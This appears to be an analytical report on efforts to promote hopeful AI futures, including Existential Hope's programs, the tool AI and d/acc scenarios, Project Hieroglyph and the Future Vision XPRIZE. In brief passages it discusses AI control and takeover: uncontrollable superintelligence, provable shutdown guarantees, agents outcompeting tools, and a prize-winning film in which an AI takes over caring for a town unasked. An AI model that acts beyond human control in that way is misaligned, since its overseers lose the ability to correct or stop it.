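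Nine teams formed around the leading goals. Each team worked out why existing institutions fell short, sketched a better one and had other people criticise the design. It then built a small prototype, such as a draft policy or a survey, and planned how to turn it into a working organisation. Six judges scored the results from 1 to 100 on expected impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype.

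Global governance received 40 of the 142 votes and safe development received 31, together half the total. "Future visioning and scenario planning" received only 14, even though this was an Existential Hope event. Some voters may have thought of visions as a means rather than a goal, but even a sympathetic group of experts considered other work more pressing.

The $10,000 first prize went to the Flourishing Foundation. Its four founders planned to develop measures of well-being and publish an index based on them. They would then use people's ratings to certify AI products that were good for their users. Two runners-up received $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would assemble a representative sample of the world's population to debate questions such as AI policy. Companies and bodies like the UN would commit in advance to paying for these debates. The Scenario Planning Institution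 would study futures that governments and corporations overlook.

The other six proposals ranged from modest to very ambitious. One team wanted governments to promise to attend a world convention once AI passed agreed technical milestones, a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check. Another wanted an open-source operating system for brain implants, and one of its goals was to make everyone's baseline happiness a thousand times higher, though it is unclear what that would mean.

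Three months later, Duettmann and Erkers (2024) wrote in *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* that all three winning proposals were "currently being incubated into real-world institutions". Two had already changed. The Flourishing Foundation was now an "innovation lab" with weekly meetups and support for product designers, and the article didn't mention the certification. The Scenario Planning Institution had become the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which would run war games and role-plays for policymakers. These changes may have been sensible. There appears to be no later public account of whether the well-being index was published or whether the Coordinator ever held a global debate.

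### The podcast and the fellowship

Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* calls the program the organisation's "North Star". On the podcast, Duettmann and Erkers ask scientists, founders and philosophers what a good future looks like to them and how their work contributes to it. Guests have included Kevin Kelly, the physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The recent episodes that Foresight Institute lists cover a surprising amount of politics, including the rebuilding of democracy in Poland and Hungary and the case for choosing politicians by lottery. The podcast usually starts from what could go well, but it also covers safety. In one recent episode, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the safest AI might be one that is unsure what people want.

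In Foresight Institute's newsletter *Hope Drop #33*, the hosts interview each other. Erkers describes her "eucatastrophe", in which people extend their moral concern to animals and perhaps to other sentient beings. She imagines brain technology that lets a person feel an animal's fear, and hopes this would make people kinder. Her description illustrates how the program now uses the word, since she describes a future she would like without estimating how much expected value it would add.

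The fellowship lasts a year and supports seven Existential Hope fellows at a time, mostly early-career scientists and entrepreneurs. Some of their work appears in the newsletter. For example, Mahlaqua Mila Noor wrote about the future of fertility for a series called "Existential Hope in Practice". Another fellow, Fin Moorhouse, worked with MacAskill on the *Better Futures* series, which is the kind of thinking the program wants more of. But Moorhouse was already a research analyst at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, when he joined the world convention team at the 2024 hackathon. Fellows' achievements alone don't show that the fellowship helped them, because people chosen for their promise might have done as well without it.

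### The worldbuilding course and the two prizes

Worldbuilding means describing an imagined society in enough detail that readers can check whether its parts fit together. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* presents it as a way to find out what people could do now to reach a future they want. The winners of an earlier contest, for worlds set in 2045, invented the Cities of Orare, where AI-powered prediction markets pool what people know by letting them bet on future events. The prices show how likely the bettors think each event is.

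The 2025 course brings the date forward to 2035. It is free, takes about an hour and a half on the teaching site Udemy, and needs no technical background. In *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, Beatrice Erkers lists twelve guest lecturers, including the economist Anton Korinek, the historian Ada Palmer and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. The course was meant to bring in newcomers, especially from outside technical fields. Announcing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, elte said it probably offered little new to people who already worried about AI.

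Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* shows how the exercises work. Students choose a technology, explain what problem it helps to solve and describe one way it has changed life by 2035. They also decide whether it uses "Tool AI", which extends what people do, or "Replacement AI", which takes over from them. Then they say who drives its development and what unintended consequences follow, two questions that the 2023 scenarios mostly skipped.

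Anyone aged 16 or over who finished Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* could enter the AI Futures Challenge, which closed on 30 June 2026. The prizes are $5,000 for the best world overall and $1,000 each for the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and for the most inspiring vision. The program's staff judge entries on imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and whether a reader could trace a path from the present to the imagined world.

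The hard part is explaining how the present could lead to the imagined world. The course's online gallery has ten pages of worlds, with eight on the first page. In two of those eight, the big technology companies have collapsed or lost their dominance by 2035, so the path has to account for a large change in nine years. Another of the eight is a test entry.

The meme prize is the easiest way for an audience to get into the program, and the most disputed. A meme here is any short piece of media that people copy and share. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* (September 2025), elte argued that short phrases and metaphors strongly influence how people think, and that the well-known ones about the future are mostly dystopian, such as *1984*, "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe) and the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything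 into paperclips. Authorlink's *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* lists six judges, including Duettmann and the podcaster Liv Boeree.

Readers of the forum post disagreed about the cost. One thought $100 was enough and the rest of the money could save children or animals. Others feared bad publicity. A commenter called Larks replied that a cultural reference as important as *1984* would be worth a year of somebody's work, and that the winner should expect to spend many hours on an entry. Another, NickLaing, doubted that any competition had more than a 5% chance of producing something nearly as strong as *1984* or "P(doom)".

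If NickLaing is right, a $10,000 prize costs at least $200,000 per success. That might still be a bargain for a phrase that improves how millions of people think about AI. But he also suspected that a $1,000 prize would attract entries about as good, which would cut the cost to $20,000. A reader of *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* on LessWrong, another discussion site, made the more basic objection that memes tend to emerge unpredictably. The examples in the post mostly took a long time to spread, and none came out of a competition.

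Foresight repeated the prize in 2026, with a deadline of 1 November. Existential Hope accepted images, videos under two minutes, and short texts such as threads and infographics. Its four criteria were whether an entry is clear and appealing, offers a vision that is both hopeful and possible, is original, and would be shared widely regardless of who posted it. The staff pick the finalists and the Foresight community votes for the winner, so the prize goes to what appeals to Foresight's supporters, who are probably not the people a meme most needs to reach. Entrants have to post their work publicly and can't pay to promote it, which would make it easy to measure how far each entry spread.

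### Hyper-entities

The program's most unusual product is an attempt to identify futures that are already influencing people. In *Hyper-Entities*, Petrini and Erkers define a hyper-entity as a system that doesn't exist yet but is already changing how people coordinate, what they invest in and the stories they tell, because they expect it to exist. A fuller version of the definition adds that building the system would have to give humanity lasting new capabilities. The idea is close to Beckert's fictional expectations, but applies to particular inventions and institutions.

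Petrini and Erkers extracted more than 300 candidates from Foresight's podcast transcripts, its research essays and the worlds people had submitted to its gallery. They cut these to 39, in nine groups. The project's scoring scheme gives each candidate 0 to 3 points on nine axes, and a candidate needs 18 of the 27 points to qualify. The two examples below illustrate the scheme with scores that are not the project's own. They are a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption in common use and the device Erkers imagined for feeling an animal's fear.

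| Axis | What earns 3 points | Quantum computer | Animal-feeling device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existence | Nobody has built any version | 2 | 3 |
| Plausibility | Scientists are actively working toward it | 3 | 1 |
| Design specificity | A detailed model exists | 3 | 0 |
| New action space | People could do something entirely new | 2 | 3 |
| Roadmap clarity | A plan with several stages | 3 | 1 |
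| Coordination gravity | Global coordination | 3 | 1 |
| Resource pull | Massive capital | 3 | 1 |
| Narrative centrality | People use it to justify actions | 3 | 1 |
| Effects before it exists | Institutions reorganise | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 25 | 12 |

The quantum computer easily qualifies. In 2024 the US standards agency published its first standards for encryption designed to resist such a machine, so it was already changing how governments and companies protect their data before anyone had built it. The animal-feeling device would be much more novel, but it doesn't qualify because hardly anyone is organising around it.

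An excellent idea that nobody has heard of can't get onto the list. The first five axes in the table describe the invention and the route to it, and full marks on all five total only 15. The other three points needed to qualify have to come from the organisations, money, talk and institutional changes that the idea has already attracted. This follows from the definition, but it makes the list less useful to a program that wants people to imagine something new. The sources narrow the list further, since most candidates come from people whom Foresight invited or who took part in its activities.

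A high score doesn't mean that a hyper-entity is desirable, either. Qualifying candidates then get a second assessment on 14 dimensions, including whether they would concentrate power and how hard they would be to reverse. A separate 20-point score favours technologies that are democratic, decentralised, more useful for protection than for attack, and worth speeding up ahead of others. The code-breaking computer would score badly on protection. Keeping these scores separate is good because the internet boom also attracted massive capital and reorganised an industry, but much of that money was wasted.

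### From audience to action

Existential Hope tells newsletter readers that their individual choices about what to study or work on affect where society goes, and says it exists to help "doers" find their place in the future. Its activities form a series of steps, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step | Activities | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People hear about good futures | Newsletter, podcast, memes | Subscriber numbers, press coverage |
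| They picture one for themselves | Worldbuilding course and challenge | Up to 80 gallery entries, a student's comment |
| They find something to do | Events, grant listings, fellowship | Seven fellows a year |
| They change jobs, give money or found something | Hackathon grants | Three organisations "being incubated" in 2024 |
| Technology or policy changes | No separate activity | None |

The evidence is best for the first step. Foresight Institute says that the newsletter has over 17,000 subscribers, a large audience for such an abstract subject, but this doesn't show how many of them read it closely. Existential Hope lists twelve posts from mid-April to mid-June 2026, and only one has more than 16 likes. The low counts don't show that the posts go unread, because most people who read a newsletter by email never press the like button.

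The second step has little evidence behind it beyond the gallery. One student who finished the first section of the course commented that creating a vision of the future "felt really empowering". This fits Fernando's finding that people who imagine a utopia feel readier to act, but it has the same weakness, because nobody checked what the student did next. The third step depends on people applying, and those who apply for a fellowship in existential hope were probably already looking for this kind of work.

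The program's aim depends on the last two steps, but no evaluation of the program's effect on careers, funding or policy appears to be public. Foresight publishes its tax return and an independent auditor's report for 2024, though an audit checks accounts and can't show whether a podcast changed anyone's career. Donors could learn a lot about the last two steps if Foresight published where past fellows and hackathon teams are now, including the projects that failed. The second grant suggests that Future of Life Institute is satisfied, but the institute's own staff take part in the program. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, judged the hackathon and gives lectures in the course. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures program, judged both the hackathon and the first meme prize.

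Fellows would be easy to survey, but grateful people tend to say a program helped them. Choosing fellows by lottery from among the applicants would be more informative, but with only seven fellows a year, Foresight would need many years of lotteries to detect an effect unless it was very large. Smaller effects would be easier to detect in the course, which can take any number of students.

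## The AI Pathways scenarios for tool AI and defensive acceleration

AI Pathways is a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that Foresight launched in 2025. Petrini and Erkers tried to trace paths from the present to the worlds they imagined, as Foresight's worldbuilding course asks students to do. Both scenarios run to 2035. In the tool AI scenario, people get most of the benefits of AI from powerful tools with little autonomy. In the defensive acceleration scenario, many independent groups speed up technologies that protect people, and no single company or government is in charge.

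### How Petrini and Erkers built the scenarios

Foresight Institute picked tool AI and defensive acceleration because people often mention these futures but rarely describe them in detail. Most discussion concerns AGI, short timelines or centralised control, which can make other futures look unavailable. According to an article in the British magazine Prospect, society has at least four choices open to it, the first being between AGI and AI designed as a tool, although almost everyone in the industry treats AGI as inevitable.

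Petrini and Erkers drew on 26 contributors, 13 for each scenario, whom they interviewed or asked for feedback on drafts. The tool AI group included the economist Anton Korinek and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The d/acc group included Vitalik Buterin, who came up with d/acc, and Soham Sankaran of the vaccine company PopVax.

Foresight chose the contributors, and some were not neutral. Duettmann and Peterson were from Foresight, and Aguirre had published a long essay in favour of tool AI earlier that year. So it isn't surprising that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader of the launch post had polled the Effective Altruism Forum, where only one of 39 votes favoured banning AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The two results are compatible, because the poll implied a permanent ban, while Foresight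 replied that its experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would let society prepare and still build AGI later.

To get outside criticism, Foresight offered $5,000 in total to the eight people who wrote the best comments on its Metaculus questions about milestones in each future. Rewarding comments instead of accurate forecasts makes sense when it will take years to find out who was right. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the prize closed in November 2025 but people can keep forecasting until 2030, so it is too early to judge the scenarios by how the questions resolve.

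Forecasts for single milestones can also mislead. Suppose a scenario depends on five milestones and forecasters give each a 70% chance. If the milestones are independent, the chance of all five is about 17%. If they tend to happen together, it could be as high as 70%. Conditional forecasts are more useful for a vision. If forecasters gave a milestone a 20% chance under present law, but 60% if companies had to pay for damage their AI agents caused, people who wanted that future would know to campaign for that liability rule.

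### The tool AI scenario

The idea of tool AI is older than the scenario. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Foresight Institute defines tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement.

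Aguirre offers a more exact definition in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which is superb at the board game Go but can't do anything else. He thinks systems with two need careful management, and he would forbid systems with all three, which he calls full AGI. He doesn't think tools are automatically safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

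For Aguirre, meaningful human control requires that people make the important decisions and that there are guaranteed limits on what a system can do when it acts autonomously. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote, such proofs worked only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend them. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, but a proof covers only what somebody can define precisely, and a working off-switch is much easier to define than manipulation.

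Aguirre thinks that tools could provide nearly everything people want from AGI, because millions of human scientists could use them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. But he argues that if AGI does have some unique benefit, almost everyone can still enjoy it later, whereas rushing could end in disaster for all. This argument gets weaker as the wait gets longer. About 60 million people die each year, so a benefit delayed by ten years would come too late for some 600 million people, and one delayed by fifty years would come too late for a large share of those now alive.

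Aguirre expects AI to displace a huge number of workers over a period of years, even without AGI. Petrini and Erkers's scenario includes "capital dividend funds", which own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. Poverty is still a problem in the scenario in 2035. The reader who had run the poll liked the funds because people without wages could still have income and influence as owners. The reader also thought demand for physical work would lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots could do that work too.

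The funds would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $2.6 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $65 trillion, roughly what all listed American companies were worth in 2025. The dividends would therefore stay small unless AI made the economy far richer. A dividend also wouldn't by itself give citizens influence, since the fund's managers would normally vote its shares.

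### Whether agents would outcompete tools

The standard objection to tool AI is that companies will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes. An AI tool does it in ten steps that take one minute in total, but a person spends two minutes checking each step, so the job takes 21 minutes. The tool makes the worker almost three times as fast, while an agent that nobody checks is 60 times as fast. If the next model is twice as fast, the agent's time halves, but the tool's only falls to 20.5 minutes. The advantage of removing the person therefore grows as AI improves. Branwen added that agents can learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

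Countries have a similar incentive. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can do tasks at least as well as people and copy itself. Copying matters because in ordinary growth models, a fixed number of workers limits how much output extra machinery can add. In a typical model where labour earns 60% of income, doubling the machinery raises output by only about 32%, but doubling both machinery and workers doubles output. A country that gave up agents could fall far behind one that used them.

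Aguirre answers that governments can change the incentives. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he argues for legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system itself, and international cooperation. Liability could make a big difference in the example above. If an unchecked agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage each time it does the job, the expected loss is $1,000 per job. The company can ignore this loss if other people bear it. If the company has to pay, and checking reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000, 20 minutes of a $60-an-hour worker's time costs the company $20 and reduces its expected loss by $990.

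Liability works for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Aguirre therefore also wants limits on computing power and an agreement not to build AGI. He thinks countries have less reason to race than they suppose, since uncontrollable AI would take power away from whichever country built it first. But a government will accept that only if it believes that nobody can control superintelligence, and one that expects to control it would still have a reason to race. When Clearer Thinking asked Aguirre whether safe superintelligence is possible, he said that he hoped so but feared maybe not.

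Some economists propose a gentler approach, which Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) discusses. They give examples of AI that could help teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners do more, but they worry that companies will prefer AI that replaces workers. They want governments to nudge the market toward tools that help workers, particularly in health care and education, where public money already shapes technology. This would help developers build such tools, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building agents.

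### The d/acc scenario

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He offered d/acc as an alternative to e/acc, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. The *d* stands mainly for *defensive*, but also for *decentralised*, *democratic* and *differential*. Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier to harm people or easier for them to protect themselves, preferably without depending on a powerful central authority. He wants society to speed up protective technologies, such as indoor air cleaning, vaccines, secure computer hardware, and systems that let users add corrections to misleading posts.

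The direct benefit is that fewer people get hurt. Buterin also argues that free and decentralised societies survive more easily where defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, which leaves a lot of power to its cantons and has stayed independent partly because its mountains are hard to invade. If technology could make defence that easy everywhere, people would have less need of a strong ruler to protect them.

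In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested making people liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would have to cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could use it to favour one side, but it would still be a big exception to decentralisation.

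Petrini and Erkers describe what d/acc might look like in daily life. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries, and can disconnect from the main electricity grid during a blackout. Local energy spreads because it becomes profitable, and the most successful projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to leave it. Local farms in containers and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers among universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, but poorer regions remain exposed to blackouts.

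These details are specific enough for a critic to check. One reader objected that batteries are far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity. (An average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, so three days of backup would take about seven ordinary home batteries.) The reader also thought that farms under artificial light would waste energy, that most scientists would rather specialise, and that very small nuclear reactors would make sense in remote parts of Alaska but struggle to compete elsewhere.

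The point about batteries is the most damaging to the scenario as a whole. The cheaper storage that the reader recommended, such as compressed air and pumped hydropower, works best at a large scale, so the most affordable way to make a region resilient may not be the most decentralised. "Flying Cows", the 2023 workshop scenario, had too little detail for anyone to raise such an objection. But the launch post has only four comments, two of them from the project itself.

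### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

Many technologies don't clearly pass or fail Buterin's test:

| Technology | Use in defence | Use in attack | Can people use it without a central authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air filters | Remove airborne germs | Almost none | Yes |
| Rapid vaccine production | Stops an outbreak early | Protects an attacker's own side before it releases a germ | Partly |
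| AI that finds software flaws | Owners repair them | Intruders exploit them | Yes, and so can intruders |
| Missile shield | Stops incoming missiles | Lets its owner strike without fearing retaliation | No |

Air filters are clearly defensive, but a rival could reasonably see a missile shield as preparation for war. In a discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a forum post about routes to a good future, one participant notes that people have usually found it hard to tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. The participant thinks better verification could help. If inspectors could confirm that a country had built only the defensive half of a system, its neighbours would have less reason to arm themselves in response.

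Whether an AI system that finds software flaws favours defence or attack depends on who gets it first. Suppose a system can find 100 flaws in a widely used program. If the program's owners get the system a month early and repair 95 of the flaws, intruders will find only five. If everyone gets it on the same day, intruders can use all 100 until the repairs arrive. But giving defenders a head start means that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central power that d/acc is meant to avoid.

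*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, explores a similar problem in a scenario where AI is decentralised and the outcome can be either resilience or chaos. A world where anyone can download and modify powerful models needs strong defences in place early enough.

This is also where the two pathways conflict. Aguirre warns that once a company releases a model's weights, users can remove most of its safety measures, so he wants strict limits on what companies release. A d/acc supporter would worry about the power these limits give to whoever keeps the weights. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers how society might combine the pathways. Aguirre's compromise is to keep control of dangerous capabilities centralised but spread the benefits through public ownership, payments to people whose data trained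 the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. That would spread income and access, but most people would still have to trust those in control.

### How agents changed the picture by 2026

Agents arrived quickly, at least in software. According to *The Future of AI is Personal*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, coding and research agents took over in late 2025 and continued to dominate the market in 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, had predicted something very similar. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK's Government Office for Science in June 2026, says AI has already transformed software development and cybersecurity.

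This makes the tool AI pathway harder to follow. Early in 2025, Aguirre wrote that most AI systems left the key decisions to people. By the end of that year, this was no longer true of much programming, and people who wanted society to adjust to tools before building agents no longer had that option. Governments that wanted the tool AI future would now have to take away products that companies depend on, which is much harder than discouraging products that don't exist.

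Agents are also hard to ban because they differ little from tools. The Mozilla.ai post describes them as language models that have access to software and run in a loop until they reach a goal. Anyone with a capable model can add the loop. A law would probably have to restrict what AI systems may do without a person's approval instead, such as moving money or changing hospital records. Tool AI may last longest in fields like medicine, where the law usually requires a licensed person to take responsibility.

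The effect on d/acc is less clear. An agent that can search for software flaws all night is useful to a small company with no security staff, but also to a criminal. Much depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws that agents find, and on whether poorer organisations can afford to run the agents. The scenario describes inequality between communities with and without backup power, and a similar inequality could easily appear in cybersecurity.

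The AI Futures Project has since written its own positive vision, Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a wish list and a road map. Plan A begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, where AI development is on course to go badly, and sets out what the forecasters think people should do from there. A new version of the tool AI scenario would need a similar starting point, with agents already widely used, and would have to explain who could persuade companies to restrict those agents and why the companies would agree.

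## Commissioning optimistic science fiction to influence technologists

Few engineers will read a scenario with milestones and enabling conditions, but many read science fiction. The American novelist Neal Stephenson thinks the right stories could help them at work. In his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*, Stephenson recalls giving a talk about the decline of the American space program and society's general inability to carry out large projects. People at the conference told him science fiction could help. Some said it draws people into science and engineering, which he thought was true but obvious.

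Neal Stephenson describes what he calls the hieroglyph theory, which other people proposed. The theory is that a good science fiction story gives engineers a plausible, fully worked-out picture of a world where some invention already exists, and they can organise their work around it. His examples are Isaac Asimov's robots, Robert Heinlein's rocket ships and William Gibson's cyberspace. Jim Karkanias of Microsoft Research compared these to hieroglyphs because they are simple symbols whose meaning everyone agrees on.

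A shared symbol is supposed to reduce the need for coordination. In a large laboratory, hundreds of specialists each work on a small part of the problem and try to explain it to one another in emails and slides. A group of 300 contains 44,850 pairs of people who could misunderstand each other. If all 300 have the same finished machine in mind, each can check their own part against that picture. Stephenson compares this to a free market, and managing everyone from above to a Politburo running an economy.

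A science fiction story leaves out most of what engineers have to agree on, and what it depicts may be wrong. In *Destination Moon* (1950), a film that Heinlein co-wrote, the whole ship lands on the Moon. Apollo's engineers had to give up that familiar design to get there. In 1962, NASA decided to leave the main ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, a plan that needed a much smaller rocket.

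Stephenson's essay also describes a case where a clear shared picture wasn't enough. NASA could have kept the space shuttle's huge fuel tanks in orbit at modest extra cost, roughly tripling the mass it put there. Space experts campaigned for years to use them, but NASA let the tanks burn up. Stephenson puts much of the blame for stagnation on managers who avoid risk because shareholders might sue, and better stories wouldn't change that.

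### Project Hieroglyph and the tall tower

Michael Crow, president of Arizona State University, told Stephenson that science fiction writers were the ones who had been slacking off. Stephenson responded by founding Project Hieroglyph, which worked with the university's new Center for Science and the Imagination. In *Thinking Big*, Stephenson (2013) told writers to avoid "hackers, hyperspace, and holocausts". Ideally, each writer would choose an innovation that a young engineer could make substantial progress on within a career.

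The anthology *Hieroglyph: Stories and Visions for a Better Future* (2014) has seventeen stories, each followed by the author's notes on research and conversations with scientists, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Hieroglyph*. *Innovation starvation, Hieroglyph, and stories to Get Big Stuff Done* (Shenoy, 2016) describes several of them. In one, by Cory Doctorow, hobbyists send robots to the Moon to print building materials for later settlers. Karl Schroeder's story uses augmented reality to explore how groups make decisions. The rule about an engineer's career favours stories about machines, so Schroeder's comes closer than most to the institutions for which a shared picture of the future seems most necessary.

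The project's best-known engineering work is on a steel tower 20 kilometres high, the setting of Stephenson's own story. He got the idea from technical work by Geoffrey Landis, a scientist and science fiction writer, and asked Keith Hjelmstad, a structural engineer at Arizona State, whether anyone could build it. A rocket launched from the top could carry about twice the usual payload.

Hjelmstad explains the calculation in Project Hieroglyph's *Structural Design of the Tall Tower*. If the tower only has to hold up its own weight and a payload, the steel it needs equals the payload multiplied by (*e*^µ − 1), where µ is the weight of a cubic metre of steel times the tower's height, divided by the steel's strength. The world's tallest building, the Burj Khalifa, weighs half a million tonnes. A 20-kilometre tower carrying that weight would need about 5 million tonnes of steel, or about 10 times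 the payload. A 40-kilometre tower would need about 60 million tonnes, or about 120 times the payload.

Wind makes the problem much harder. The tower would have to withstand jet stream winds that could reach 90 metres per second without buckling. Hjelmstad's team gave it a base covering about 25 square kilometres and a narrow neck where the wind is strongest. One design needed around 250 million tonnes of steel, fifty times the simple estimate. At $700 a tonne, the steel alone would cost $175 billion. Some of the horizontal braces would be longer than any existing bridge span, and robots would probably have to build the tower because the air at the top is too thin and cold for people.

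Nobody has started to build the tower. Hjelmstad concluded that it is possible in theory, and found new research questions about the jet stream and how air flows through structures made of ever smaller trusses. This is a real result, but it only weakly supports the hieroglyph theory. The novelist got the idea from a technical paper and passed it to an engineer, who was working on it before the story came out. The published story has not become a symbol that large numbers of engineers organise their work around.

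The authors promoted the book to people who might use it. The Center for Science and the Imagination's *Apocalypse Moon* lists a visit to Google in September 2014 and an event in Washington the next month. The center has continued to publish fiction, but there appears to be no second Hieroglyph anthology. Shenoy thought one story had already come true in India, where conservationists were using drones against poachers, but Kaziranga National Park in Assam had tried this in 2013, a year before the book appeared.

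### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Twelve years after the anthology, Stephenson helped judge a much more expensive attempt to produce hopeful science fiction, the Future Vision XPRIZE, which Peter Diamandis launched in March 2026. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Diamandis was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. He challenged the reporter to name one positive film about technology, and asked why anyone would want to live in the future if films showed them nothing better. He thought the prize was needed more than ever because people's fear was growing along with the technology. His model was *Star Trek*, in which people and machines mostly cooperate.

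The organisers also believe that stories come before inventions. The company behind the final tells guests in Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters* that the future "almost always arrives first as a story", citing the submarine, the video call and the trip to the Moon.

Entrants to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* submitted a three-minute film or trailer showing a "compelling, hopeful" future that technology has made possible, along with a treatment of up to twelve pages. They could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. The winner would get $2.5 million to make a feature film and $100,000 in cash, four runners-up would get $100,000 each, and ten finalists $10,000 each. With a later audience award of $50,000, these prizes come to $3.15 million, less than the advertised $3.5 million.

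More than 2,500 entries had arrived by the deadline in August. Some people complained about the judging and the content of certain videos. XPRIZE replied that a partner was managing the review and that XPRIZE itself had not yet been directly involved in judging. It removed videos it considered inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final stages.

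XPRIZE (2026) announced four judges in August: Stephenson, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, Mira Lane of Google, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) lists a fifth judge, John Zissimos of Salesforce, at the Los Angeles final on 25 September. Two of the five judges worked for companies that sold AI and backed the prize.

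Most of the other main backers also have a financial or professional interest in AI:

| Backer | Part in the prize | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Technology partner, supplied a judge, will help make the film | Develops the Gemini models and the AI film tool Flow |
| Salesforce | Presenting sponsor, supplied a judge | Sells AI agents to businesses |
| ARK Invest | Sponsor | Invests in AI companies |
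| Ben Horowitz | Individual backer | Co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI |
| Jed McCaleb | Donor | Founded the Astera Institute, which funds AI research |
| Xsolla | Sponsor | Sells payment services to game developers, so its interest is less direct |

Google also has an interest in how the films are made, because a successful feature would advertise its Flow tool as well as a hopeful future. In its call for entries, Google named Flow and said it hoped to make films easier to produce.

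### *The Gifted*

*The Gifted*, a trailer by an independent filmmaker who goes by Jeff Synthesized, won both the Future Vision XPRIZE and the public vote. In it, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her diary and recordings of her voice. Something then emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). The runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*.

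Jeff Synthesized developed the project alone and made the trailer with AI. Diamandis had said he didn't want an AI to write and make a film "without a human in the loop", and one person directing AI tools seems to meet that condition.

The story has the quality that Bain and colleagues found people respond to, since its future society is warmer as well as more advanced. It is less reassuring as a picture for engineers, because in the published summaries nobody in the town chooses to have an AI look after them, and the summaries don't mention how anyone could switch it off. A safety researcher could describe the plot as a loss of control that happens to turn out well. The full film may deal with this, and would be better if it did.

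The funding terms are a little unclear because Moonshots called the $2.5 million a grant, while Mega describes it as an equity investment, which would normally entitle the investor to part of any profit. Republic Film, an investment platform, also plans to let the public buy a stake, and Moonshots hoped to raise at least another $1 million this way. The large prize has attracted many hopeful trailers, but any effect the film has on technologists will come only after its release.

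Metagov, a nonprofit that studies self-government online, runs a smaller competition called the Protopian Prize for stories in which people work toward freer societies, run into obstacles and make real changes. Kevin Kelly is a judge. The competition has separate prizes for stories about public AI and about democratic futures, so entrants have to consider who controls a technology as well as what it can do.

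### Whether fiction moves technologists

People who believe in these projects usually cite inventors' own accounts. Their favourite example is that Captain Kirk's communicator inspired Martin Cooper of Motorola, who made the first handheld mobile phone call in 1973. Shenoy repeats this story, and *A Cyberpunk 2077 perspective on the prediction and understanding of future technology* (2023) treats Motorola's 1996 StarTAC as the realisation of *Star Trek*'s vision. But Cooper said in 2015 that his real inspiration was the wrist radio worn by the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy. Motorola had also made portable radios for American soldiers in the Second World War, so it had little need for either fictional device as a model.

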